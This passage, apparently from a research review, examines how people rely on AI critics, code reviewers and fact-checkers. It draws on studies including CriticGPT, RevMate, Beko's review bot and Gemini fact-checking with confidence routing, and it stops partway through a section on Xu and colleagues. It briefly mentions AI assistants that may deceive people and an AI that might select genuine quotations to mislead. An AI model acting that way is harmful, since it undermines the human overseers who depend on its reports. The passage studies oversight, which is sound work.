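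Nobody independently verified which of these answers were flawed. The 24% may therefore include good answers that reviewers marked down because of a persuasive but mistaken critique, and the 76% may include bad answers whose faults reviewers wrongly dismissed.

### Errors that every rater would share

McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from ratings but introduce new and consistent ones. Companies use the ratings to train models, and when a thousand raters work separately and make unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out in training. But if all the raters use the same critic and it regularly misses a certain kind of error, they will regularly miss it too, and a model trained on their ratings may learn that this kind of error carries no penalty.

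CriticGPT had blind spots of this sort. The version trained without the additional search learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Contractors offer little protection against these omissions, because they can delete a false comment when they see it but have to search the code themselves to notice a missing one. They seldom added comments, perhaps because the critic had usually found everything they would have found, or because an already completed form made them less inclined to look. Having contractors write their own review before seeing the critic's could have separated these explanations, but the experiment had no such condition.

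The best test would be to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ratings, then see which writes better code. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better training.

OpenAI's later reviewer, which can run code and search a whole project, does more of the filtering itself. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to comment only when the expected savings from fixing a real bug outweighed the time to check the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs as a result. Developers at the company changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues also call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already started to rely on the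 reviewer this way, although undetected bugs are not yet a prominent problem there.

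## Professional code reviewers given an automated review

People who work from an AI's list of bugs may stop looking for bugs that aren't on it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers who had a median of ten years' programming experience. They kept more than 80% of the issues an AI raised. In ordinary work, the share of AI comments that developers adopt has ranged from 7% to 74% across studies, partly because the studies count different things.

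### The experiment

The researchers planted 48 problems, about one for every 63 lines, in six small programs that each had a Java and a Python version. Roughly three in ten were functional bugs. The rest, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program, made the code slower or harder to maintain.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition: with no help, starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), or starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this complete review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. It simulated an AI reviewer far better than any available at the time.

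The supplied comments were already in the developer's code editor. As in the CriticGPT experiment, a comment stayed in the review unless the developer removed it, and developers could also reword comments or add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition.

| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
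| Supplied issues the reviewer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the reviewer added (derived) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Different lines that all reviewers together commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

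Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average, but the averages in the table imply 81%. The 89% was probably calculated by weighting every review equally, which would mean that reviewers deleted a larger share of the issues in longer lists. Overall, they deleted between 11% and 19% of the issues, apparently a smaller share than the contractors who worked with CriticGPT did.

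### Where reviewers looked

Reviewers still searched for issues themselves when they were given an automated review. An unassisted review contained 7.7 issues, about two of them planted, so reviewers found between five and six other issues on their own. Reviewers who started with the complete list added 5.6, about the same number.

But the assisted reviewers searched in fewer places. They stayed close to the lines that the supplied review had mentioned, while unassisted reviewers tended to comment on different parts of a program from one another. This narrower focus adds to the risk, which McAleese and colleagues raised, that people using the same critic will miss the same problems it does.

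Results on the planted problems suggest that this narrower search did harm. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of these problems on average, yet the final reviews contained only about 50%. Reviewers found only about one in seven of the planted problems ChatGPT had missed if they kept all of its correct findings, or a little over one in five if they kept 89% of them.

Unassisted reviewers found half of all the planted problems. If they had found as few of the problems ChatGPT missed as assisted reviewers did, they would have had to find nearly all the ones it caught, which is unlikely. Assisted reviewers were therefore probably worse than unassisted ones at finding the problems ChatGPT missed, which canceled out their gain on those it caught. These estimates are rough because they mix means with medians and come from few reviews. In the statistical model, the overall effect of ChatGPT's review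 was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from half to twice the odds of finding a given problem.

ChatGPT reported no issues in the Python version of a stopwatch program, although the program contained four planted ones. Comparing people who received this report with unassisted reviewers of the same program would show directly how a mistaken report of no issues affects reviewers. But the 24 reviews were spread over 12 programs, so only about two people can have seen ChatGPT's report on this one.

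### More minor issues, and no time saved

Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other issues that unassisted reviewers found averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only loosely, but they seldom gave the same issue opposite ratings. ChatGPT's review thus led to longer lists of mostly minor issues without helping people find more serious ones. For example, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear, but it missed a bug that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

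The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Reviewers with the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote everything themselves. Tufano and colleagues attribute the extra time to understanding and checking the supplied comments, which suggests that people didn't adopt them blindly. However, every comment in the complete review was correct, so we can't tell from people keeping them all whether they checked the comments or deferred to the review.

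### Suggested comments at Mozilla and Ubisoft

Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, gave code reviewers an AI assistant, RevMate, to use in their normal work. The 59 participants worked at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and at the video game company Ubisoft. They used RevMate in 587 reviews over five or six weeks. It ran on GPT-4o and filtered out some of its weaker comments before showing the rest.

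Reviewers could edit, publish or ignore each suggested comment, and if they ignored one, the tool prompted them for a reason. The author of the code saw a suggested comment only if the reviewer published it.

Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as useful tips for the reviewer or the developer, but didn't publish them. Some of these comments raised a question that made the reviewer look around the code, and one participant said that what they found there was the most useful part.

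Reviewers thought only a minority of the comments they ignored were wrong. At Mozilla, they turned down more than nine in ten comments, but they contradicted the AI by calling a comment incorrect only 33% of the time. They called 35% of comments trivial. At Ubisoft, they called 15% incorrect and 15% trivial, and opened another 34% without giving a verdict.

The reviewers accepted about 18% of suggestions for restructuring code but only about 5% of comments on how it functioned. This may be because tidiness is more a matter of taste, so a suggestion to restructure code is less likely to be false than a claim that the code will fail.

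Reviewers published 82 of the 119 accepted comments unchanged and shortened most of the others. At Ubisoft, the code's authors later revised the code near 74% of the accepted comments, compared with 73% of comments written by people. The accepted comments therefore seem to have been about as useful as human ones, although some revisions may have had other causes.

Nobody independently checked the comments that reviewers ignored, so some may have described real bugs. At Ubisoft, reviewers took a median of 16 seconds to deal with a comment they didn't accept, which is enough time to recognize a trivial remark but often too little to investigate a subtle bug.

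### Why "resolved" doesn't mean "agreed"

The figure was far higher at Beko, a home-appliance company. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,335 of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. A bot based on GPT-4 had commented on 1,568 of them. The developer who opened a pull request had to label each comment before merging the change. Of the 1,408 comments in the final analysis, developers labeled 73.8% "Resolved" and 21.3% "Won't Fix".

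"Resolved" meant that the author had implemented the suggestion. But Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have used it for comments they hadn't implemented, since they needed to choose a label to proceed. An author may also make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing, without thinking the bot was right. The share marked "Resolved" ranged from 55% to 90% across the three projects.

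*Automated code review* (Cihan, 2025), a thesis, describes the same 73.8% as comments that developers "engaged with". This is even looser, because a developer who studies a comment, finds it mistaken and labels it "Won't Fix" has also engaged with it.

A change to the code doesn't prove that the author fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The author first reformats the line. The function behaves as before, but the platform marks the reviewer's comment as outdated, and someone counting changed lines would record a success. The author then blocks negative numbers but forgets zero, so someone testing only −3 would also record a success.

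Developers can also agree with a comment without adopting its suggestion. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 88,011 pieces of replacement code that AI reviewers proposed in 300 open-source projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted only if the code's author brought the line closer to the suggested version and the project merged the change. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's suggestions and 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

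The researchers then read 383 conversations in which someone had replied to an AI suggestion that the code's author didn't adopt. In 28.7% of them the suggestion was incorrect, but in 24.0% the developer agreed with the AI about the problem and fixed it in a different way. In other cases someone wrote "Fixed" but the code didn't change afterward.

Replies show more directly what developers think. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues collected 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had replied to. They labeled 297 by hand and had GPT-5.1 classify the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3%, and brought a colleague into the discussion for 7.3%.

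Developers dismissed 43% of the rejected comments as false alarms. Another 42% were valid, but the developer had chosen the criticized approach deliberately or preferred a different style. So developers considered about 24% of all comments with replies to be false alarms, and declined another 24% that were reasonable advice.

More than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments got no reply, so these shares may not apply to its comments in general. Some developers may have fixed the problem without replying, and others may have ignored the comment. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, so older figures probably understate how often developers accept comments from newer AI reviewers.

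### Bugs that the AI doesn't mention

Nobody knew which bugs the code in the field studies contained, so the studies can't show how many bugs people missed because an AI review didn't flag them. They do show that the absence of a flag is poor evidence that code is safe, and that people sometimes add little to the AI's review.

In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code with known security flaws. It often missed critical ones, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker hide database commands in ordinary input. Most of its comments were about minor matters such as style and typos. No human reviewers took part, so the study shows only that the AI missed serious flaws that people would have to catch.

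One developer at Beko worried that reviewers would assume the review bot had already reported any other problems. After the bot arrived, human comments per pull request fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in one of the company's projects, but rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in another and hardly changed across the three projects overall. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the developer was right.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the team behind the research on code suggestions, analyzed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. When AI agents started the review or several of them took part, they usually posted a summary of the change and a person responded with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked very reasonable, and the project merged it. In most of the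 projects, these reviews were faster than human-only reviews. The person may have inspected the change carefully before writing a short comment, or may have relied on the AI's summary.

The study also reports more "review smells", or warning signs of poor reviewing, when AI takes part. Most of the increase came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that checks every change will trigger this warning however well it works, so the increase is weak evidence of missed bugs.

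Some code may have no human reviewer to accept or overturn the AI's verdict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84.0% of AI-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or were reviewed only by AI agents. People may still have looked at some of these without commenting. Projects don't seem to treat an AI review as automatic approval. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.20% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. The gap may partly reflect which changes people thought worth reviewing.

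### Why acceptance varies so much

| Study | Who decided | What counted as acceptance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Reviewer in an experiment | Leaving the issue in the review | 81–89% |
| Cihan and colleagues | Author of the code | Labeling the comment "Resolved" | 73.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Developer who replied | Agreeing to act on the comment | 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues, on code suggestions | Author of the code | Merging code close to the suggestion | 16.6% |
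| Olewicki and colleagues | Reviewer at work | Publishing the comment | 7–8% |

Some of this variation comes from different defaults. In the laboratory, a comment stayed unless the reviewer deleted it, while at Mozilla and Ubisoft it disappeared unless the reviewer published it.

The share of code that is faulty also affects how often reviewers accept an AI's warnings. Suppose an AI flags 60% of faulty passages and 10% of sound ones. If half of all passages are faulty, as might happen in an experiment with planted bugs, 86% of its warnings are correct. If only 5% are faulty, 24% are correct. A reviewer who judged every warning correctly would therefore accept far fewer in the second case, with no difference in trust or care. The laboratory programs were also small and self-contained, so ChatGPT saw all the relevant code. An AI reviewer in a workplace has to understand a small change to a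 large system, which makes false alarms more likely.

A false comment also has worse consequences at work than in the experiment. Nobody had to act on the experiment's reviews, but a Ubisoft reviewer who published a bad suggestion did so under their own name and wasted a colleague's time. Embarrassment alone probably doesn't explain the low acceptance, because Mozilla reviewers accepted about as few comments even though these appeared under RevMate's name.

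Too many false positives can also make people ignore the feedback and miss real issues, according to a developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025). GitHub first aimed for thoroughness but changed its goal after learning that developers prefer fewer, more useful comments, according to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

Developers know things about their own code that an outside reviewer doesn't. When CodeRabbit suggested error handling for one function, the developer replied that they didn't intend to have any during the prototype phase. Lab participants were reviewing strangers' programs and couldn't know whether an odd choice was deliberate. Developers may also reject good comments because they are defensive about their work. Still, developers at Beko reported accepting most comments on their own code, so ownership doesn't always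 make people resistant.

Finally, it may matter whether the AI comments automatically or only when someone asks. Automatic review is now common. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reports that the company's assistant is used on more than 90% of its pull requests. People who request a review are probably less sure of their own judgment and more willing to accept the AI's, but none of these studies compares requested reviews with automatic ones. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has inspected the code. This should keep the AI from narrowing the reviewer's first search, but they didn't test it.

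## Checking facts with nine versions of an AI assistant

In fact-checking experiments, researchers can use claims whose truth they already know, so they can see what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that ChatGPT's correct explanations helped people judge claims, while its wrong explanations left people less accurate than chance. Jain and colleagues then varied which parts of an AI's output people saw, to find out which parts cause the harm.

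### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Si and colleagues used 200 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose contributors had tried to write claims that would fool other people. They recruited 80 people online, divided them into five groups of 16, and had each person judge 20 claims. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search system. A third saw a verdict on the claim with a short explanation, both of which ChatGPT generated from the same passages. The fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation, and the fifth saw two explanations arguing for opposite answers.

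| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table therefore implies that people who saw only its explanation overrode the verdict about 18% of the time, and that only about 43% of those overrides were correct. They judged 74% of the claims correctly, so they would have done better to accept every verdict.

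People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, with almost the same overall accuracy. But they spent about as long on the claims ChatGPT got wrong as on those it got right, which suggests that they seldom noticed the errors. Some wrote that they just trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

When people correctly overrode an explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled this false, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as the Bronx. A careful reader could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. Mistaken overrides came mostly from memory or guesswork. One participant accepted a false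 claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

People shown both the passages and the explanation took as long as people shown only the passages, and showing both didn't significantly improve accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

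Jain and colleagues worked with 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from a reply about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The sentences weren't written to fool anyone, and most were fairly easy for the AI to check.

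The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict on the sentence. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

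The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, recruited online and working without AI help, were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several of them was right on 80.6%. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

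Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used the people's verdict on these 280, a method they call confidence-based hybridization. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone. The AI's confidence score determined whose verdict was used, so nobody had to judge case by case whether to trust the AI.

Even with perfect evaluators, routing could have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. The published accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody checked the other 125, which were in sentences where the AI was more confident. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

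### What each group saw

In the next round, the researchers gave people the AI's help on the uncertain sentences. This could easily have backfired, since the AI was now less accurate than the people it was helping. They set up ten separate groups with an average of 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- **Search results** were the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
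- **Evidence** was the AI's selection of relevant quotations, word for word from those pages. People who saw evidence could also see the search results.
- **Reasoning** listed the claims in the sentence and explained what the evidence showed about each.
- **Judgments** were the AI's verdicts on the whole sentence and, if the reasoning was there too, on each claim.
- **Confidence** was a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

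One group saw only search results, and one saw search results with evidence. Six saw different combinations that included reasoning, judgments or confidence scores. The last group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and one with the case against.

The researchers repeatedly warned people that the assistant could be wrong, to prevent blind trust. A tutorial told people that it was still learning and made mistakes. Its help appeared in a box labeled as experimental, with a warning that it could be misleading, and each verdict carried a note that it could be incorrect. Any over-reliance in the results occurred despite these warnings.

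### Help and harm

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were out, Bridgers (2024) argued for looking separately at the items the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. The table below does this for the 280 uncertain sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimated from the published regression coefficients and overall accuracies, and may be off by a point or two.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Final verdicts that differed from the AI's (derived) | Share of those that were correct (derived) |
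|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 42% | 58% |
| Search results | about 72% | about 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 38% | 67% |
| Judgment and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | 34% | 61% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 44% | 26% | 67% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 84% | about 46% | 28% | 65% |
| Two opposing cases | about 69% | about 58% | 42% | 55% |

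The other three groups saw either the overall judgment alone or a mix with no judgment. They were significantly more accurate than unassisted people when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored roughly 53% to 57%, which was lower than the unassisted group's score, but not significantly.

The paper reports the unassisted group's overall accuracy as 69.3% in a figure caption and 67.3% in the appendix. If the group was right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, its overall accuracy must have been about 67.4%, so the appendix is almost certainly correct. People with evidence scored 73.3% overall, a gain of six points over the appendix figure but only four over the caption figure.

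Showing people the AI's reasoning and judgments together had the largest effects on their accuracy, both good and bad. It cut their errors by about half when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, they gave over a quarter fewer correct answers than unassisted people. Taking into account how often the AI was right or wrong, the help added about nine points to overall accuracy in the first case and took away about seven in the second. The small net gain was not statistically significant.

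By contrast, evidence without reasoning or judgments added about five points through the sentences the AI got right and about one through those it got wrong. People who saw only this evidence had no verdict to adopt, so they probably improved by reading the quotations. They may sometimes have guessed the AI's view from the quotations it chose, but this doesn't seem to have misled them much.

The search results alone made almost no difference to accuracy, although people who saw them took the longest per sentence. The evidence came from the same searches, so the AI apparently helped by selecting a few relevant quotations. People were slower with every version of the assistant than without help, even when it supplied a finished verdict.

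Showing people a case for each answer also had little effect. Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for both answers, and this group had to read about twice as much text as any other. People may have ignored it.

### How far people deferred

The last two columns of the table use the method from the opening section. This slightly overstates how often people mistakenly rejected the AI's verdict, because the researchers counted answers such as "can't confidently assess" as wrong. For groups that didn't see a single overall judgment, the columns only show how often they disagreed with the AI and how often they were right when they did.

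People who saw reasoning and judgments overrode the AI about 26% of the time, compared with 18% in the experiment by Si and colleagues. They still overrode it too rarely, because the AI was wrong on 39.5% of these sentences and a perfect evaluator would have overridden it on all of those.

About two thirds of the overrides were correct, the same share as for the evidence group's disagreements with the AI. The evidence group did better overall because it disagreed more often. In every row of the table, more than half of the disagreements were correct, so each of these groups was more accurate than the AI on the sentences where they differed. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, only about 43% of overrides were correct. Routing helps explain the difference because it leaves people with cases where the AI is often wrong.

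The figures also allow a rough test of whether people adopted the AI's verdicts blindly. Without help, people disagreed with the AI on about 42 of every 100 sentences. When they saw the AI's reasoning and judgments, they disagreed on about 26, so the help led them to agree with the AI on 16 more. The AI was right about roughly nine of those 16 and wrong about seven.

If people had given in to the AI on a random selection of the sentences where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, the AI would have been right in about 42% of these cases. The actual share was about 56%, so people seem to have accepted the AI's reasoning more often when it was correct, although it also led them to give up many correct answers. These are net changes between different groups of people, and nobody recorded individuals changing their minds.

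In a further trial, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI got wrong. This is some evidence against the idea that people over-rely on AI only because they can't be bothered to check. But a larger bonus might have worked, and the assisted groups took part a week later than the unassisted one.

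### Sound evidence behind a wrong verdict

The experiment doesn't establish that people can resist bad evidence more easily than bad verdicts because, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, some of the AI's wrong verdicts may have been based on sound evidence.

The explanation about Charles Evans Hughes is an example. Someone who saw only the facts it reported would have correctly judged the claim true, while someone who followed its verdict would have judged the claim false. If many of the AI's errors were like this, people in the evidence group did well on them because the evidence was sound and they had nothing misleading to resist.

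To find out, experts would have to rate the quotations themselves, and researchers would then look at what people did when the quotations were misleading. Si and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by separating claims whose retrieved passages contained all the necessary evidence from claims whose passages were missing some. People who saw only the passages were much less accurate when evidence was missing. Incomplete evidence can therefore lead people to wrong answers even without a verdict, although the claims with missing evidence may also have been harder in other ways.

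The distinction may not matter much to someone designing a tool. If an AI is better at finding quotations than at interpreting them, it makes sense to hide its conclusions, whatever the psychology behind it. The distinction matters more if the AI might choose quotations to mislead. We can learn little from this experiment about how people would cope with genuine quotations selected dishonestly, because the assistant had learned to look for evidence on both sides and software checked that every quotation came from the search results.

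The statistical case for showing people evidence is also weaker than the case against showing them judgments. The improvement in overall accuracy had a p-value of 0.023. That would be decent support from a single comparison, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline. If none of the nine had worked and the comparisons were independent, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong.

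"No harm" is imprecise too. Where the AI was wrong, evidence raised accuracy by 2.5 points, but the margin of error is around eight points either way, so a modest fall is possible. By contrast, reasoning and judgments lowered accuracy (p < 0.001), and did so again in the trial with bonuses. In that trial, evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, which wasn't statistically significant.

### When a verdict would help more

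Whether it is better to show a verdict depends on how often the AI is right. If people's accuracy on right and wrong verdicts stayed as it is in the table, evidence alone would work better when the AI was right less than about 75% of the time, and reasoning and judgments would work better above that.

But at almost the same point, the AI alone becomes more accurate than both groups. If it were right on 76% of the sentences, people with either kind of help would score between 75% and 76%. So there is hardly any range of AI accuracy in which showing people the verdict is the best option, because people do better with evidence alone when the AI is less accurate than this, and the AI does better without them when it is more accurate.

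This is only a rough calculation, since people would probably behave differently with a more accurate assistant. But it fits what Jain and colleagues found when they tried different kinds of help at different levels of AI confidence. Some kinds of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone did better still, so mixing kinds of help brought no improvement.

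### The combined result, and what practice changed

The researchers had 264 people rate the 280 uncertain sentences using the evidence, and took a majority vote on each. The vote was right on 84.5% of them. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing the uncertain sentences to unassisted people and 87.7% for the AI alone, a complementarity that most experiments fail to find.

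The last two points may not be due to the evidence. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, when people were new to the task. The assisted ratings came later, and anyone from the earlier rounds could take part, so many of these raters had already practiced. Jain and colleagues mention practice as one possible reason for the high score.

A later round compared assisted and unassisted ratings more fairly, because both came from the same pool of practiced raters at the same time. Unassisted people were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly above the evidence group's earlier score.

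| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy in the later round (majority vote) |
|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence now made no significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's judgments and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The confidence scores evidently didn't protect people enough, even though the AI's confidence was low on every one of these sentences and the score was a reasonably accurate guide.

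Practiced people have more to lose from a verdict that is wrong four times in ten, and less to gain from quotations they could find themselves, which would explain the change. The change could also have other causes. People could join more than one group in this round, so some of the unassisted raters had probably worked with the assistant before. The less capable raters may also have dropped out over time. Routing held up better than assistance did, since every combination in the table still beat the AI alone.

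*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about routing in a preregistered fact-checking experiment. People saw the AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. The best policy was to accept the AI's answer when it was confident and have people judge the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on those remaining cases barely improved accuracy.

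When people saw confident predictions, they gave them too little weight and would have done better to follow them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people overrating their own information, since they judged the AI's reliability about right. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So people can check less carefully because of an AI's verdict and still override it too often.

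How much people can add also depends on the AI. The fact-checker in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every verdict to the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested another recent model in several domains. Routing some cases to unassisted people gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

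## Answering hard questions with the AI's two best guesses shown

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by about ten points, to roughly the AI's own level, and two thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had got right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), where people who questioned an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot and unaided people.

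### Questions from nine sources

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. Some tested knowledge, including graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Others were reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench), factual questions that call for a web search (FACTS Search) or questions about long stories (QuALITY). Three sources contained transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, and people had to say whether its behavior was suspicious.

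The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its verdict. A group of 420 lay people answered without suggestions.

The researchers then picked out the questions on which the AI was least confident and set some aside for tuning, which left 122. The unassisted answers came from the first group. Another 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and 59 more worked on questions that the AI had split into subtasks. About three people answered each question in each condition.

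Everyone, including the "unassisted" participants, could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. The researchers also recruited the three groups separately, so some of the differences between the groups may come from who was in them rather than from the help they received.

### Two thirds of the gain

| Individual accuracy | 46 questions the AI got right | 76 questions the AI got wrong | All 122 |
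|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

With three answers to each question, these percentages imply that people gave 104 correct answers without suggestions and 140 with them. Questions the AI had got right made up only 38% of the set but accounted for 24 of the 36 additional correct answers.

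The 17.4-point gain on questions the AI got right was statistically significant, while the 5.3-point gain on those it got wrong was not. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance. But individuals did slightly better with help even where the AI was wrong, so this isn't over-reliance in the stricter sense of doing worse with help than without it. The 12-point difference between the two gains is also uncertain, because the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points.

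Unassisted people were right in 44 answers where the AI alone was wrong, and wrong in 78 where it was right. With the AI's suggestions, these numbers became 56 and 54. Most of the improvement came from people being wrong less often where the AI was right, and their accuracy ended up almost equal to the AI's.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the three people's answers went to a vote. Majority accuracy was 35.2% without suggestions and 38.5% with them, a difference of four questions. Xu and colleagues also report how well someone could do by always choosing correctly between the vote and the AI, so this result can also be split by whether the AI was right. The number of correct majority votes rose from 24 to 30 on questions the AI got right and fell from 19 to 17 on questions it got wrong.

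Voting raised the accuracy of unassisted people by nearly seven points, but it raised the accuracy of people who saw the AI's suggestions by only 0.2 points. A likely reason is that people who had read the same suggestions made the same mistakes. McAleese and colleagues feared that a shared critic would have this effect. The fall from 19 to 17 could easily be due to chance, but Shi and colleagues found a much larger fall.

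### When the first guess is wrong

When the AI's first suggestion is wrong, the second may still give people a correct answer to adopt, which a single wrong verdict cannot. The suggestions also came from a separate request in which the AI could search the web and run code, so even the first could differ from the verdict the researchers used to sort the questions.

People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the verdict was wrong, 22.0% of the adopted answers were correct, compared with 28.9% of the answers from people who rejected the suggestions. The people who adopted a correct answer in these cases must have chosen a suggestion other than the verdict, probably the AI's second guess. If so, slightly more than half of the correct answers to these questions came from people who adopted one of the AI's suggestions.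 Some of the modest gain on questions the AI got wrong may therefore come from people choosing between its guesses rather than answering independently.

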